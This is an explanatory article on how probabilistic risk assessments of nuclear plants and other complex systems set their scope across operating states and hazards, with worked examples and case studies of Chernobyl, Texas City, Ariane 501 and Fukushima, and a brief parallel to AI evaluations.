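# Scoping risk assessments of complex systems to cover untested operating modes and hazards

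## What a probabilistic risk assessment computes and what its scope means

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured estimate of what can go wrong in a complex system, how likely it is and what would follow. Outside the United States, most engineers call it a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Its most developed use is in nuclear power, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency at a given plant by counting them. Analysts model the plant, estimate how often its parts fail and work out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor. The result covers only the conditions included in the model. A model of a reactor at full power does not cover the weeks when it is shut down for refuelling, with some of its pumps out for repair. Choosing which conditions to include is the problem of scope, and people who test AI systems now face a version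 of it.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a set of NASA slides (Boyer, 2017), traces the fault tree to Boeing and Bell Labs, whose engineers used it around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons. NASA tried the approach during the Apollo programme and then dropped it. The nuclear field adopted it in the early 1970s, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, is considered the first modern PRA. By Boyer's account, the study was set aside until the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when it turned out to give insights into the accident that were hard to get any other way.

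### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk using three questions: What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses these questions. Each answer to the first question is a scenario, to which the analyst attaches a probability and a measure of damage. Under this definition, the risk is the complete set of these triplets.

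Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, as many people prefer to do. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death have the same product, but few people would treat them as equivalent. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) accept this point in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff, but note that a single number is easier to compare with a numerical safety goal. The choice of definition makes little difference when every scenario in a sum ends in the same kind of damage, as in most of the calculations below.

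Critics of WASH-1400 objected that its list of scenarios could be incomplete because the real list is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. They also pointed out that the objection applies equally to whatever society might build in place of a reactor. Their reply fairly answers the objection that nobody can think of everything, but it helps less when the analysts knew about a condition, such as a shutdown reactor, and chose to leave it out.

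### One accident, step by step

An accident sequence starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation. One example is a loss of offsite power, in which the plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and that heat must be removed. At the pressurised-water plant that NRC (2022) chose as the reference for a large modern PRA, each reactor has two emergency diesel generators, and three auxiliary feedwater pumps to supply the steam generators that remove the heat. Electric motors drive two of these pumps and a steam turbine drives the third, so one pump can run even if both diesels fail.

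An event tree sets out what may happen next. It branches on whether each system or action the plant needs succeeds, such as whether the diesels start, the steam-driven pump runs, or the crew restores power in time. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence, which ends with either a safe core or core damage.

A fault tree supplies the probability at a branch. It starts from a failure, such as "no power from either diesel", and works down to the causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. Suppose each diesel fails to start 3% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of cases. But a single cause, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both machines, can disable the pair. If such common causes add 0.0006, the total is 0.0015. Common-cause failure is why a second backup usually adds less safety than multiplying the individual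 failure probabilities suggests. WASH-1400 drew attention to it, and to human error, as contributors to risk.

Siu and colleagues use 0.05 per year as an illustrative frequency for the loss of offsite power. The other numbers in this small tree are invented. The steam-driven pump fails 4% of the time. If it fails, the crew has little time to restore power and misses the deadline in half of cases. If it runs, the crew has until the plant's batteries are drained and misses that deadline in 2% of cases.

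| What follows the loss of offsite power | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A diesel starts | 5.0 × 10⁻² | Core safe |
| No diesel; pump runs; power back in time | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Core safe |
| No diesel; pump runs; power back too late | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |
| No diesel; pump fails; power back in time | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core safe |
| No diesel; pump fails; power back too late | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |

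The two damaging sequences have a combined frequency of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A real tree would branch further, since a diesel that starts may stop an hour later, and a full model may contain thousands or millions of sequences. Analysts still multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow, then add up the sequence frequencies.

This arithmetic assumes, as Siu and colleagues explain, that initiating events occur at random at a constant rate λ, and that each has the same independent chance p of meeting failed defences. Accidents then also occur at random, at the rate λp. The chance of at least one accident in t years is 1 − e^(−λpt), which is very nearly λpt when λpt is small. An accident frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year therefore means about a 0.2% chance of an accident over forty years, not an accident at regular intervals of 20,000 years.

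### Three levels and two measures

A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. Its main result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. A Level 2 PRA starts from the damaged core and assesses whether the containment building holds and, if not, how much radioactive material escapes and when. A Level 3 PRA follows that material into the surroundings and estimates illness, deaths, contaminated land and economic loss, which depend on the weather, the population and the speed of evacuation. The estimates become less precise at each level, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a background paper for the public, because the behaviour of a molten core and the direction of the wind are harder to estimate than the failure rate of a pump.

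Under the NRC's safety goals, the risk of prompt death that reactor accidents add for someone living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of the prompt-death risk that Americans generally face. A parallel limit applies to cancer. Strictly, only a Level 3 PRA can check whether a plant meets these goals. Because such studies are laborious, regulators mostly use CDF as a substitute for the cancer goal and the large early release frequency (LERF) as a substitute for the prompt-death goal. LERF is the frequency of accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly and unmitigated, before emergency measures can protect the people nearby. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the corresponding targets as a CDF below 10⁻⁴ and an LERF of 10⁻⁵ per year.

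Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for American reactors. The CDF ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year across 61 units, with a median near 5 × 10⁻⁵. The LERF ranged from about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year across 55 units. They used the CDF estimates to calculate a roughly 0.5% chance per year of a core damage accident somewhere in the country. These figures include fires, floods and earthquakes, but they count only accidents that begin during power operation. They therefore exclude the risk while a plant is shut down, though they are easily quoted as the plant's total risk.

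### Scope, and the sum behind it

Siu and colleagues warn readers to compare CDF estimates only between PRAs of the same scope. Scope has four dimensions:

- the sources of harm, which at a nuclear site include the reactor core, the pool of spent fuel and the dry storage casks;
- the operating states, meaning periods in which the plant's configuration and conditions are similar enough for analysts to model them as one;
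- the hazards, or sources of initiating events, such as equipment failure, fire, flood and earthquake;
- the level of consequence, from core damage to harm to the public.

NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, a web page on the agency's reference-plant study, lists a fifth factor, the population at risk, which is either workers on the site or the public outside it. This factor could equally be treated as part of consequence.

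Even a very broad study excludes something. The reference-plant study covers both reactors, the spent fuel, every operating state and both internal and external hazards, but it excludes sabotage, fresh fuel and the effects of ageing on equipment. The label "full-scope" does not guarantee complete coverage, and its use varies. The NRC applies it to this study, which covers all operating states, while Siu and colleagues use it for assessments that cover internal and external hazards, without mentioning shutdown. In the stricter sense, a full-scope assessment explicitly models all operating states and all hazards.

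Operating states need separate treatment because the arithmetic of accident sequences assumes constant rates. Over a whole year that assumption fails, since a shutdown changes both the disturbances a plant is likely to suffer and the equipment available to meet them. Analysts therefore divide the year into states within which constant rates are a fair approximation, and add the results:

R = Σₛ fₛ Σₕ λ(h|s) × P(damage|h,s)

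Here fₛ is the fraction of the year that the plant spends in state s, and λ(h|s) is the frequency of initiating events from hazard h per year spent in that state. P(damage|h,s) is the probability that such an event leads to damage, which analysts calculate using event trees and fault trees. In the small tree above, with the plant at power, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.05, or 6 × 10⁻⁵. The sums run over states and hazards, "damage" specifies the level of consequence, and the analyst repeats the calculation for each source of harm. Moving the plant between states carries a transition risk, which needs a separate term.

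The last factor can vary a good deal between states. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* works through an event tree for a reactor that has lost its normal supply of feedwater, in which a small pump in the control-rod system can make up the loss only 5% of the time. If the core is producing little heat, as it does soon after a refuelling outage, the same pump might be enough. But the probability of damage rises in other shutdown states, where the crew has drained part of the coolant or taken backup systems out of service.

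A hypothetical reactor shows how this affects the total. It spends 90% of the year at power, 8% in ordinary shutdown and 2%, about a week, shut down with its coolant partly drained for maintenance.

| Operating state | Fraction of year | CDF per year spent in the state | Contribution per calendar year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power operation | 0.90 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 54% |
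| Ordinary shutdown | 0.08 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% |
| Drained shutdown | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 36% |
| Whole year | 1.00 | | 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

An assessment of power operation alone gives 9 × 10⁻⁶, about 54% of the true total. You cannot tell from that figure that a state is missing, because an omitted state contributes zero to the sum. The rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is per year spent in the drained state, so one week in that state contributes only 6 × 10⁻⁶, and the rate does not breach the 10⁻⁴ target even though it is the larger number.

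A power-only assessment also can't show the benefit of safer shutdown practices. Suppose the operator halves the time in the drained state and spends the time saved in ordinary shutdown. The total falls from 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.38 × 10⁻⁵, about the same reduction as cutting the risk of power operation by 30%.

The early assessments nevertheless concentrated on full power. NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants published in 1990, covered power operation only. According to the NRC's background paper, a Level 1 analysis usually starts at full power because the conditions are well understood. Full power was also a natural starting point because a reactor spends most of the year at power, with its core producing the most heat and its equipment in a standard arrangement, whereas conditions during an outage change from day to day. Siu and colleagues credit a French study of around 1990 with shifting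 opinion. It found that CDF during low power and shutdown (LPSD) operation could under some conditions be comparable to CDF at full power. LPSD covers everything other than operation at or near full power. The NRC then commissioned LPSD analyses of two American plants.

### The corresponding terms for AI

Asking the same question about AI systems requires only three terms. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions, including the tasks, instructions, available software tools and time limit. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so its errors can change files, accounts or other systems as well as produce a bad answer. Safeguards are measures that developers add to a model to prevent harmful use or action. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening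 inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and monitoring what the model does. A developer can test the same model with its safeguards on or off, and with or without tools, and a result from one arrangement may not hold in another.

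## What an assessment can leave out

Assessments leave out conditions for different reasons, which call for different remedies. After an accident, people often describe the conditions that led to it as rare, untested, unmodelled or unforeseen, as if these words meant much the same thing.

### Rare, untested, unmodelled and unforeseen

A rare mode is one the system seldom enters. An untested mode is one in which nobody has run the system under realistic conditions. An unmodelled mode is one the analysts knew about but left out of the calculation. An unforeseen mode is one nobody had identified.

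An assessment can fully account for a rare operating mode. The hypothetical reactor above spends 2% of the year in the drained shutdown state, so the analyst multiplies that state's risk by 0.02. People can also prepare well for rare conditions. Airliners seldom lose an engine during take-off, but manufacturers test for it and pilots practise it in simulators. Rarity contributes to gaps indirectly, because a rare mode produces little operating experience and an analyst short of time will be tempted to drop it.

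A risk model may well include an untested mode. Almost none of the accident sequences in a probabilistic risk assessment have been tested from start to finish, because it would be too dangerous to, for example, cut off a working reactor's cooling to see whether the core melts. Analysts instead construct each sequence from component failure data, simulations and judgement. The total risk estimate then includes a term for the untested mode, but the evidence for that term is weak.

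| Kind of mode | What is missing | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Operating experience | Modelling the mode with its true share of the time |
| Untested | Evidence from realistic conditions | A test, or a rule against entering the mode |
| Unmodelled | A term in the sum | A model, or an upper limit on the missing term |
| Unforeseen | An entry on the list | Safety margins, monitoring, investigation of near misses |

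One mode can fit several rows. An unforeseen mode is normally untested too, because nobody plans a test for a condition they haven't listed. A mode can also be untested without being rare, as the first Ariane 5 launch showed. "Unforeseen" is the hardest of the four to apply, because it depends on whose knowledge is considered. For example, a designer may have known for years about a danger the operators had never heard of.

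### Completeness uncertainty

Nuclear engineers usually describe these gaps using terms from *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), an NRC document better known as NUREG-1855. It divides uncertainty from limited knowledge into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. Model uncertainty arises when analysts could represent something in several defensible ways and have not agreed on one. Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model omits entirely.

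Analysts can handle the first two types inside the model. They give an uncertain failure rate a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation, or they vary a disputed assumption and see how much the result changes. They can do neither for a contributor the model leaves out, so the error band around a core damage frequency for power operation stays the same width whether or not the plant has a dangerous shutdown state.

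Completeness uncertainty has a known part and an unknown part. The known part covers what the analysts deliberately left out. Drouin and colleagues give several reasons for leaving something out. A method for modelling it may not exist yet. A plant may have no earthquake PRA, or its owner may have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. The analysts may believe that a contributor, such as fires started by earthquakes, is negligible and lack the resources to check. Experts may also disagree about how to model an effect on risk, such as that of ageing equipment or the way an organisation is run. PRAs typically omit both of these effects.

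The unknown part covers whatever nobody has recognised, but the line between it and the known part is less clear than it sounds. Drouin and colleagues' list of examples includes both effects whose existence nobody has recognised and effects that everybody recognises but nobody can agree how to treat.

They also treat incompleteness as a limit on the model's scope, not as an uncertainty in itself. A study explicitly limited to power operation can be accurate about power operation. The uncertainty is about the plant's total risk, and it matters when somebody uses the narrower figure for a decision that depends on the total.

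In these terms, an unmodelled mode belongs to the known part and an unforeseen mode to the unknown part. An untested mode that is in the model creates parameter or model uncertainty instead. Analysts can address the known part by extending the model, or by using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. Neither works for an item nobody has thought of, so for the unknown part Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins and on a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category was an attempt to quantify the unknown part, but a regulator still needs the margins in case that estimate is wrong.

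### How analysts screen hazards

No team can model every hazard in detail, so each PRA begins with a long list and shortens it by screening. Screening removes a hazard or state from detailed analysis if it meets a stated criterion for contributing little to risk. When the team documents these decisions, a reviewer can check what was left out.

The first step is to list the hazards. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) calls for a systematic survey of hazards across a wide range of sizes and frequencies, so that analysts do not accidentally leave out an important one. Analysts usually build detailed models for six groups of hazards: internal events such as equipment failures, internal floods, internal fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods. An appendix lists further hazards to consider, and a simplified analysis is enough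 for many of them.

Next come the qualitative criteria, which require no calculation of risk. An avalanche cannot reach a plant in the middle of a desert. Drouin and colleagues give four examples of acceptable grounds for removing a hazard:

- it would not cause a plant at power to shut down, and it would not affect equipment needed to deal with accidents that start at power;
- it cannot occur close enough to the plant to affect it, taking into account how large and how frequent such events can be;
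- it would not lead to core damage within a chosen period, such as 24 hours, or afterwards, even if the crew's later emergency measures did nothing;
- the analysts have already covered it under another hazard.

Several rules limit what analysts can leave out. They may not remove a scenario because the operators would probably correct the problem, since that probability needs estimating. They also may not remove a hazard just because the plant meets its design requirements for it. A full calculation could still give a frequency too high to ignore. Analysts should also walk through the plant to confirm that the doors, drains and walls they are relying on are there.

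Frequency criteria come third. The 2009 American PRA standard, issued by the mechanical engineers' society ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), allows analysts to drop an external hazard on either of two numerical grounds. The first is that the event the plant was built to withstand occurs less than once in 100,000 years on average and leads to core damage in less than a tenth of cases. The second is that a bounding or demonstrably conservative analysis puts the core damage frequency from the hazard below 10⁻⁶ per year. These are nearly the same limit, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 is 10⁻⁶, or 1% of the 10⁻⁴ target for the whole plant.

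The same standard sets stricter limits for individual initiating events. An analyst may drop an event with a frequency below 10⁻⁷ per year, unless it breaks the reactor vessel or opens a path around the containment. The limit rises to 10⁻⁶ if core damage would also require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail. The analyst then models whatever remains in detail or adds a pessimistic estimate of it to the total.

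Screening also depends on the decision being made. Suppose a plant owner wants to change an operating rule that applies only at power. Drouin and colleagues point out that the change would not affect shutdown risk, so the owner could decide without a shutdown model. The lack of one would matter a great deal for a decision about maintenance during outages.

The requirements in ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022), a later edition, apply only to a plant at power, so a PRA could meet all of them without covering outages. The standard explicitly excludes only one kind of hazard, deliberate attacks such as sabotage and terrorism.

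### Two ways that screening goes wrong

Each criterion applies to one item at a time, so analysts can drop many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose they drop twenty external hazards, each with a calculated frequency just under 10⁻⁶ per year. Together, these could contribute up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than the entire risk of the hypothetical reactor in the previous section. Dividing a hazard more finely has a similar effect. A fire risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year is too large to drop, but if an analyst splits it evenly among ten rooms, each room contributes 5 × 10⁻⁷ and could be dropped.

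This objection matters less when the screening estimates are pessimistic, as they should be. If the true values average a tenth of the estimates, the twenty hazards together contribute 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is noticeable but would rarely change a decision. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to set the screening limits low enough that they are unlikely to drop anything significant. A simpler safeguard is to keep a running total of the estimated risk from everything screened out and report it with the result.

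The other failure, which is harder to spot, is to leave a hazard out of one operating state because it was harmless in another. The reasons for dropping it may no longer hold. In an example with invented numbers, a pump room floods once in 10,000 years. At power, a watertight door protects the neighbouring room and a second set of pumps is ready, so only one flood in a thousand leads to core damage. The resulting frequency is 10⁻⁷ per year, and the analysts reasonably drop the hazard. During an outage, workers prop the door open for a hose and dismantle the second set of pumps, so one flood in ten leads to core damage. Maintenance on pipes full of water also makes floods ten times as frequent. The core damage frequency is then 10⁻⁴ per year spent in this state. If the state takes up 2% of the year, it contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ per calendar year, about twenty times as much as at power. All three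 changes are ordinary during maintenance.

Drouin and colleagues therefore require analysts to apply the qualitative criteria separately to each mode of operation. A hazard that passes at power does not automatically pass at low power or shutdown. For example, the first criterion is partly about whether a hazard would make the plant shut down, and any hazard passes that part of the test if the reactor has already shut down.

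### Chernobyl, 1986

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test at low power. That year, the nuclear safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published an account that relied on Soviet officials and emphasized the operators' rule violations. The group revised that account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, and included a later Soviet commission's findings as an annex. The analysis that preceded the accident was the reactor's design documentation, which was not a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

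The 1986 Chernobyl test was meant to check a safety feature that nobody had tested on Unit 4 before it entered service in December 1983. If the plant lost its electricity supply, the turbine would keep spinning for a while, and the designers wanted to use that energy to run the cooling pumps. A test at Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers modified the equipment and tried again in 1984, 1985 and 1986.

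The crew at Chernobyl planned to run the test at a thermal power of 700 megawatts. As they lowered the power, it fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear, and they could bring it back only to 200, about 6% of full output. They went ahead anyway. In 1986 Soviet experts said that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. The IAEA group later established that no such rule existed, though it thought there should have been one.

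Two features of the reactor made this state dangerous. The first was that more steam in the core could speed up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and so more steam. Engineers had measured and calculated this effect only above half power. The Soviet commission found no calculations or experimental data for lower power levels, and concluded that the designers had not expected any danger there.

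The second was the design of the control rods. Below its neutron-absorbing section, each rod carried a length of graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons than water does. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The effect depended on how many rods were already partly inserted, and the operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15. According to research cited by the commission, with the equivalent of only seven, the emergency shutdown system would have added to the reaction for the first eight seconds.

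Specialists had discovered the rod problem in late 1983, during the initial start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4 and of a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes, but he did not make them. The IAEA group reported a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect would matter would never arise. People dropped the hazard because they thought it improbable, which is a kind of screening, but nobody had estimated the probability or listed the operating states in which the hazard might matter.

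The classification therefore depends on whose knowledge is considered. The operators did not foresee the rod effect. They thought the minimum number of inserted rods served to keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that it affected whether the reactor could shut down safely. The designers knew about the effect but had left it out of the safety analysis. The reactor passed through low power at every start-up and shutdown, but it was unusual to combine very low power with a core full of neutron-absorbing xenon, after about eleven hours at half power, and nearly all the rods withdrawn.

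How the accident began is also disputed. The IAEA group thought that the slowing pumps at least partly caused it by letting more steam form in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant, rejected this in a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that the flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator handled the change and that the power did not rise. If he was right, the rods played a larger part, and the omission that destroyed the reactor was the one known since 1983. The IAEA group did not claim to be certain about the trigger either, but judged that inserting the rods was probably decisive.

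One mistake at Chernobyl falls outside all four categories. The designers had modelled the loss of cooling water and calculated that the reaction would eventually shut itself down as steam filled the core. Calculations made in 1980, 1985 and 1987 instead showed a large increase in the reaction. A longer list of hazards would not have helped, because the analysis already included this scenario and the error was in the result.

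### Texas City, 2005

A refinery unit spends little of its life starting up, but start-up is foreseeable. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Workers were restarting part of the isomerisation unit, which makes high-octane components for petrol, according to Reiman's summary of the investigation in *BP Texas City 2005 Refinery Explosion* (2023).

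The crew overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum connected to a tall stack that vented directly into the air. The drum quickly overfilled, and the liquid shot out of the stack and ignited, according to CSB (2025).

BP had written procedures for this start-up, and crews had carried it out many times. In most of the earlier start-ups, the liquid in the tower had also risen too high. The unit had released flammable material from the same stack several times in the preceding years. BP did not investigate these events. The mode was foreseen and repeatedly exercised, but no analysis took the results seriously, so Texas City is closest to an unmodelled mode. The refinery's records already showed that the tower tended to overfill, so no new test was needed to learn this.

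Some of the omissions were unrelated to the operating mode. *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports that BP's own investigation identified four critical factors. One concerned start-up procedures and the way staff applied their knowledge and skills. Another included the siting of trailers, temporary offices that stood close to the unit. The people who died were in or near them. An analyst could have modelled the start-up perfectly and still missed most of the deaths by wrongly assuming that the population at risk included nobody near the unit.

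*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB statement released with the final report, also blamed failings beyond the unit, throughout the BP corporation. On that reading, the deeper omission was organisational, and Drouin and colleagues say PRAs typically leave out organisational factors. The two readings are compatible but lead to different remedies. Modelling start-up would have exposed the overfilling, but only a change in management would have ensured that somebody acted on it.

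### Ariane 501, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The engineers had reused its software from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. An identical backup had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

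Engineers had considered this type of failure on Ariane 4. They identified seven values that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because physical limits or a large margin would keep them within range, and they wanted to limit the load on the computer. This screening was reasonable for Ariane 4, but nobody repeated it for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full flight simulations on the ground used a software imitation of the unit instead of the real one.

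This is the clearest example of an untested mode among the four cases. Every Ariane 5 would have followed a broadly similar path, so the dangerous condition was normal flight. The mistake resembles ruling out a hazard for a reactor at power and then applying that decision to an outage. Whether to call the mode untested or unmodelled is partly a matter of taste, because either a ground test with the real unit or a calculation using the new trajectory could have revealed the overflow. The inquiry board criticised both the analysis and the testing.

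### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the plant's backup power equipment. Units 1, 2 and 3 had been running, and all three cores melted. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection, and workers had moved all of Unit 4's fuel into its storage pool.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 reached roughly 14 or 15 metres. The plant's risk assessments had covered accidents from internal causes, one reactor at a time, and left out tsunamis. But in 2008, TEPCO staff had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible if a large earthquake struck a part of the offshore trench where a government panel considered such an earthquake credible. Managers asked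 for further study and had not raised the defences by 2011.

That history suggests an unmodelled hazard, but the classification has been publicly disputed. TEPCO at first described the tsunami as beyond anything it could have assumed. A commission of the Japanese parliament rejected this in 2012 and called the accident man-made. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019. In 2022 the same court held former executives liable in a shareholders' suit, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2025. The dispute was largely about how much weight the 2008 calculation deserved. People can list a hazard without believing in it, and the distinction between known and unknown omissions does not establish how strong the evidence must be before an owner has to act.

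Assessments also left out accidents involving several reactors at once. When analysts assess each reactor alone, they can model an accident at Unit 1 while assuming that the neighbouring reactors are intact and the staff are free to help. At Fukushima, one flood disabled several units, much as contaminated fuel can disable both diesel generators in a fault tree. An explosion at Unit 1 then damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to rescue other units. Adding up the accident frequencies of individual reactors cannot represent these shared causes and knock-on effects. Engineers already knew that reactors on one site shared a coastline and a workforce, so this too was something known but unmodelled.

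Unit 4 comes closest to an unforeseen mode. It was shut down for maintenance and its reactor contained no fuel, yet its building exploded on 15 March because hydrogen from Unit 3's damaged core had flowed in through ventilation pipes that met at a shared exhaust stack. The outage also made the storage pool a greater worry, because the pool held fuel that had recently been in the reactor and still gave off considerable heat. Officials abroad feared that the pool had boiled dry. It had not, partly because maintenance work had left the space above the reactor full of water, some of which leaked into the pool. An engineer could in principle have traced the hydrogen's route from the plant's drawings, but only by considering a melting core in one unit and an outage in the next at the same time. An assessment of one reactor in one operating state gives engineers no reason to consider that combination.

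## How operation is divided into states and each state is modelled

A reactor changes throughout an outage as workers drain and refill the coolant, open and close the containment, and take pumps apart and reassemble them. A full-power model covers a single operating state, but *Insights and Improvements Based on Updates to Low Power and Shutdown PRAs* (Grobbelaar, Julius and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of potential states during outages in the thousands. Nobody can model them all, so analysts set the scope of a shutdown PRA by choosing a manageable number of states to represent the rest.

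### Outage types and operating states

The first step is to list the kinds of outage a plant goes through. For the reference-plant study described earlier, NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise for Ranking Low-Power Shutdown Plant*, a 2020 report also known as NUREG/CR-7265, gives four:

- a hot standby outage for short repairs, in which the coolant stays above 350°F (177°C) and the steam generators remove the heat;
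- a maintenance outage in which the crew cools the plant further but does not drain it;
- a maintenance outage with draining, for jobs such as fixing a leaking steam generator tube;
- a refuelling outage, in which all the fuel goes to the storage pool.

Analysts then split each outage into operating states, which differ in conditions such as coolant temperature, pressure and level, decay heat, the location of the fuel, the cooling systems available, and whether the coolant circuit and the containment are open. The table shows the states of a refuelling outage at the reference plant. The residual heat removal (RHR) system is a set of low-pressure pumps and heat exchangers that cools the core once the steam generators no longer can. The flange is the joint between the reactor vessel and its lid.

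| State | What happens | Also part of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power falls and the reactor shuts down | All maintenance outages |
| 2 | Steam generators cool the plant to 350°F | All maintenance outages |
| 3, 4 | RHR cools it to 200°F (93°C), then further | Maintenance with or without draining |
| 5A | Water fills the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure, to remove hydrogen | Maintenance with draining |
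| 5B | The crew drains coolant to just below the flange | Maintenance with draining |
| 6 | Mid-loop operation before refuelling | Maintenance with draining |
| 7 | Water fills the cavity above the vessel | |
| 8E, 8L | Workers unload the old core, then load the new one | |
| 9, 10 | The crew drains the plant again, back to mid-loop | |
| 11, 12 | The crew refills the circuit and starts to heat it | Maintenance with draining |
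| 13, 14 | The plant heats up further | Maintenance with or without draining |
| 15A, 15B | The reactor restarts and runs at up to half power | All maintenance outages |

The same step can carry different risks in different types of outage. State 4 lasts a few hours on the way to refuelling but can last days in a maintenance outage without draining. In a maintenance outage with draining, the plant can reach mid-loop much sooner after shutdown, when the fuel is still giving off more heat. The team added three separate states for such cases, which brought the list to 21, not counting the time when the vessel is empty.

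Analysts usually fix the conditions in each state at their most limiting values. Grobbelaar and colleagues recommend matching the states to the operating modes in a plant's technical specifications, the rules in its licence, because operators and outage planners already use those modes. But the modes are too broad to serve as states by themselves. "Cold shutdown", for example, covers both a full coolant circuit and one drained to mid-loop.

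Analysts can also merge states to save work. The American Nuclear Society sets rules for this in *Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2015), a trial-use standard numbered ANS/ASME 58.22. Wakefield (2018), who chaired the standard's writing group, explains in *2018 Status of “Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment”* that analysts must assign a merged group the most severe conditions of any state in it, along with the types and frequencies of initiating events found in any of those states.

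In the hypothetical reactor from the first section, ordinary shutdown and drained shutdown together contributed 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If analysts merge the two states and apply the drained state's rate to the 10% of the year they cover together, the estimated contribution rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵, about four times as much. The error is on the safe side, but the merged model shows no benefit from spending less time drained. For this reason, the standard's two more demanding levels of detail, out of three, require analysts to revisit a grouping if the first results suggest that it hides something important.

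Low power falls on the border between shutdown and full power. When analysts updated the PRA for the Dutch plant Borssele in 2012, they stopped treating low power as part of shutdown and extended the full-power state to any time the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction sustains itself. They reasoned that equipment adequate at full power is also adequate at low power. Some of the experts the NRC consulted were less comfortable with this, because initiating events appear to be more frequent per hour at low power. Many of those events occur during restarts after refuelling, when the fuel gives off less heat, and this may partly offset their higher frequency.

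### Initiating events and automatic responses

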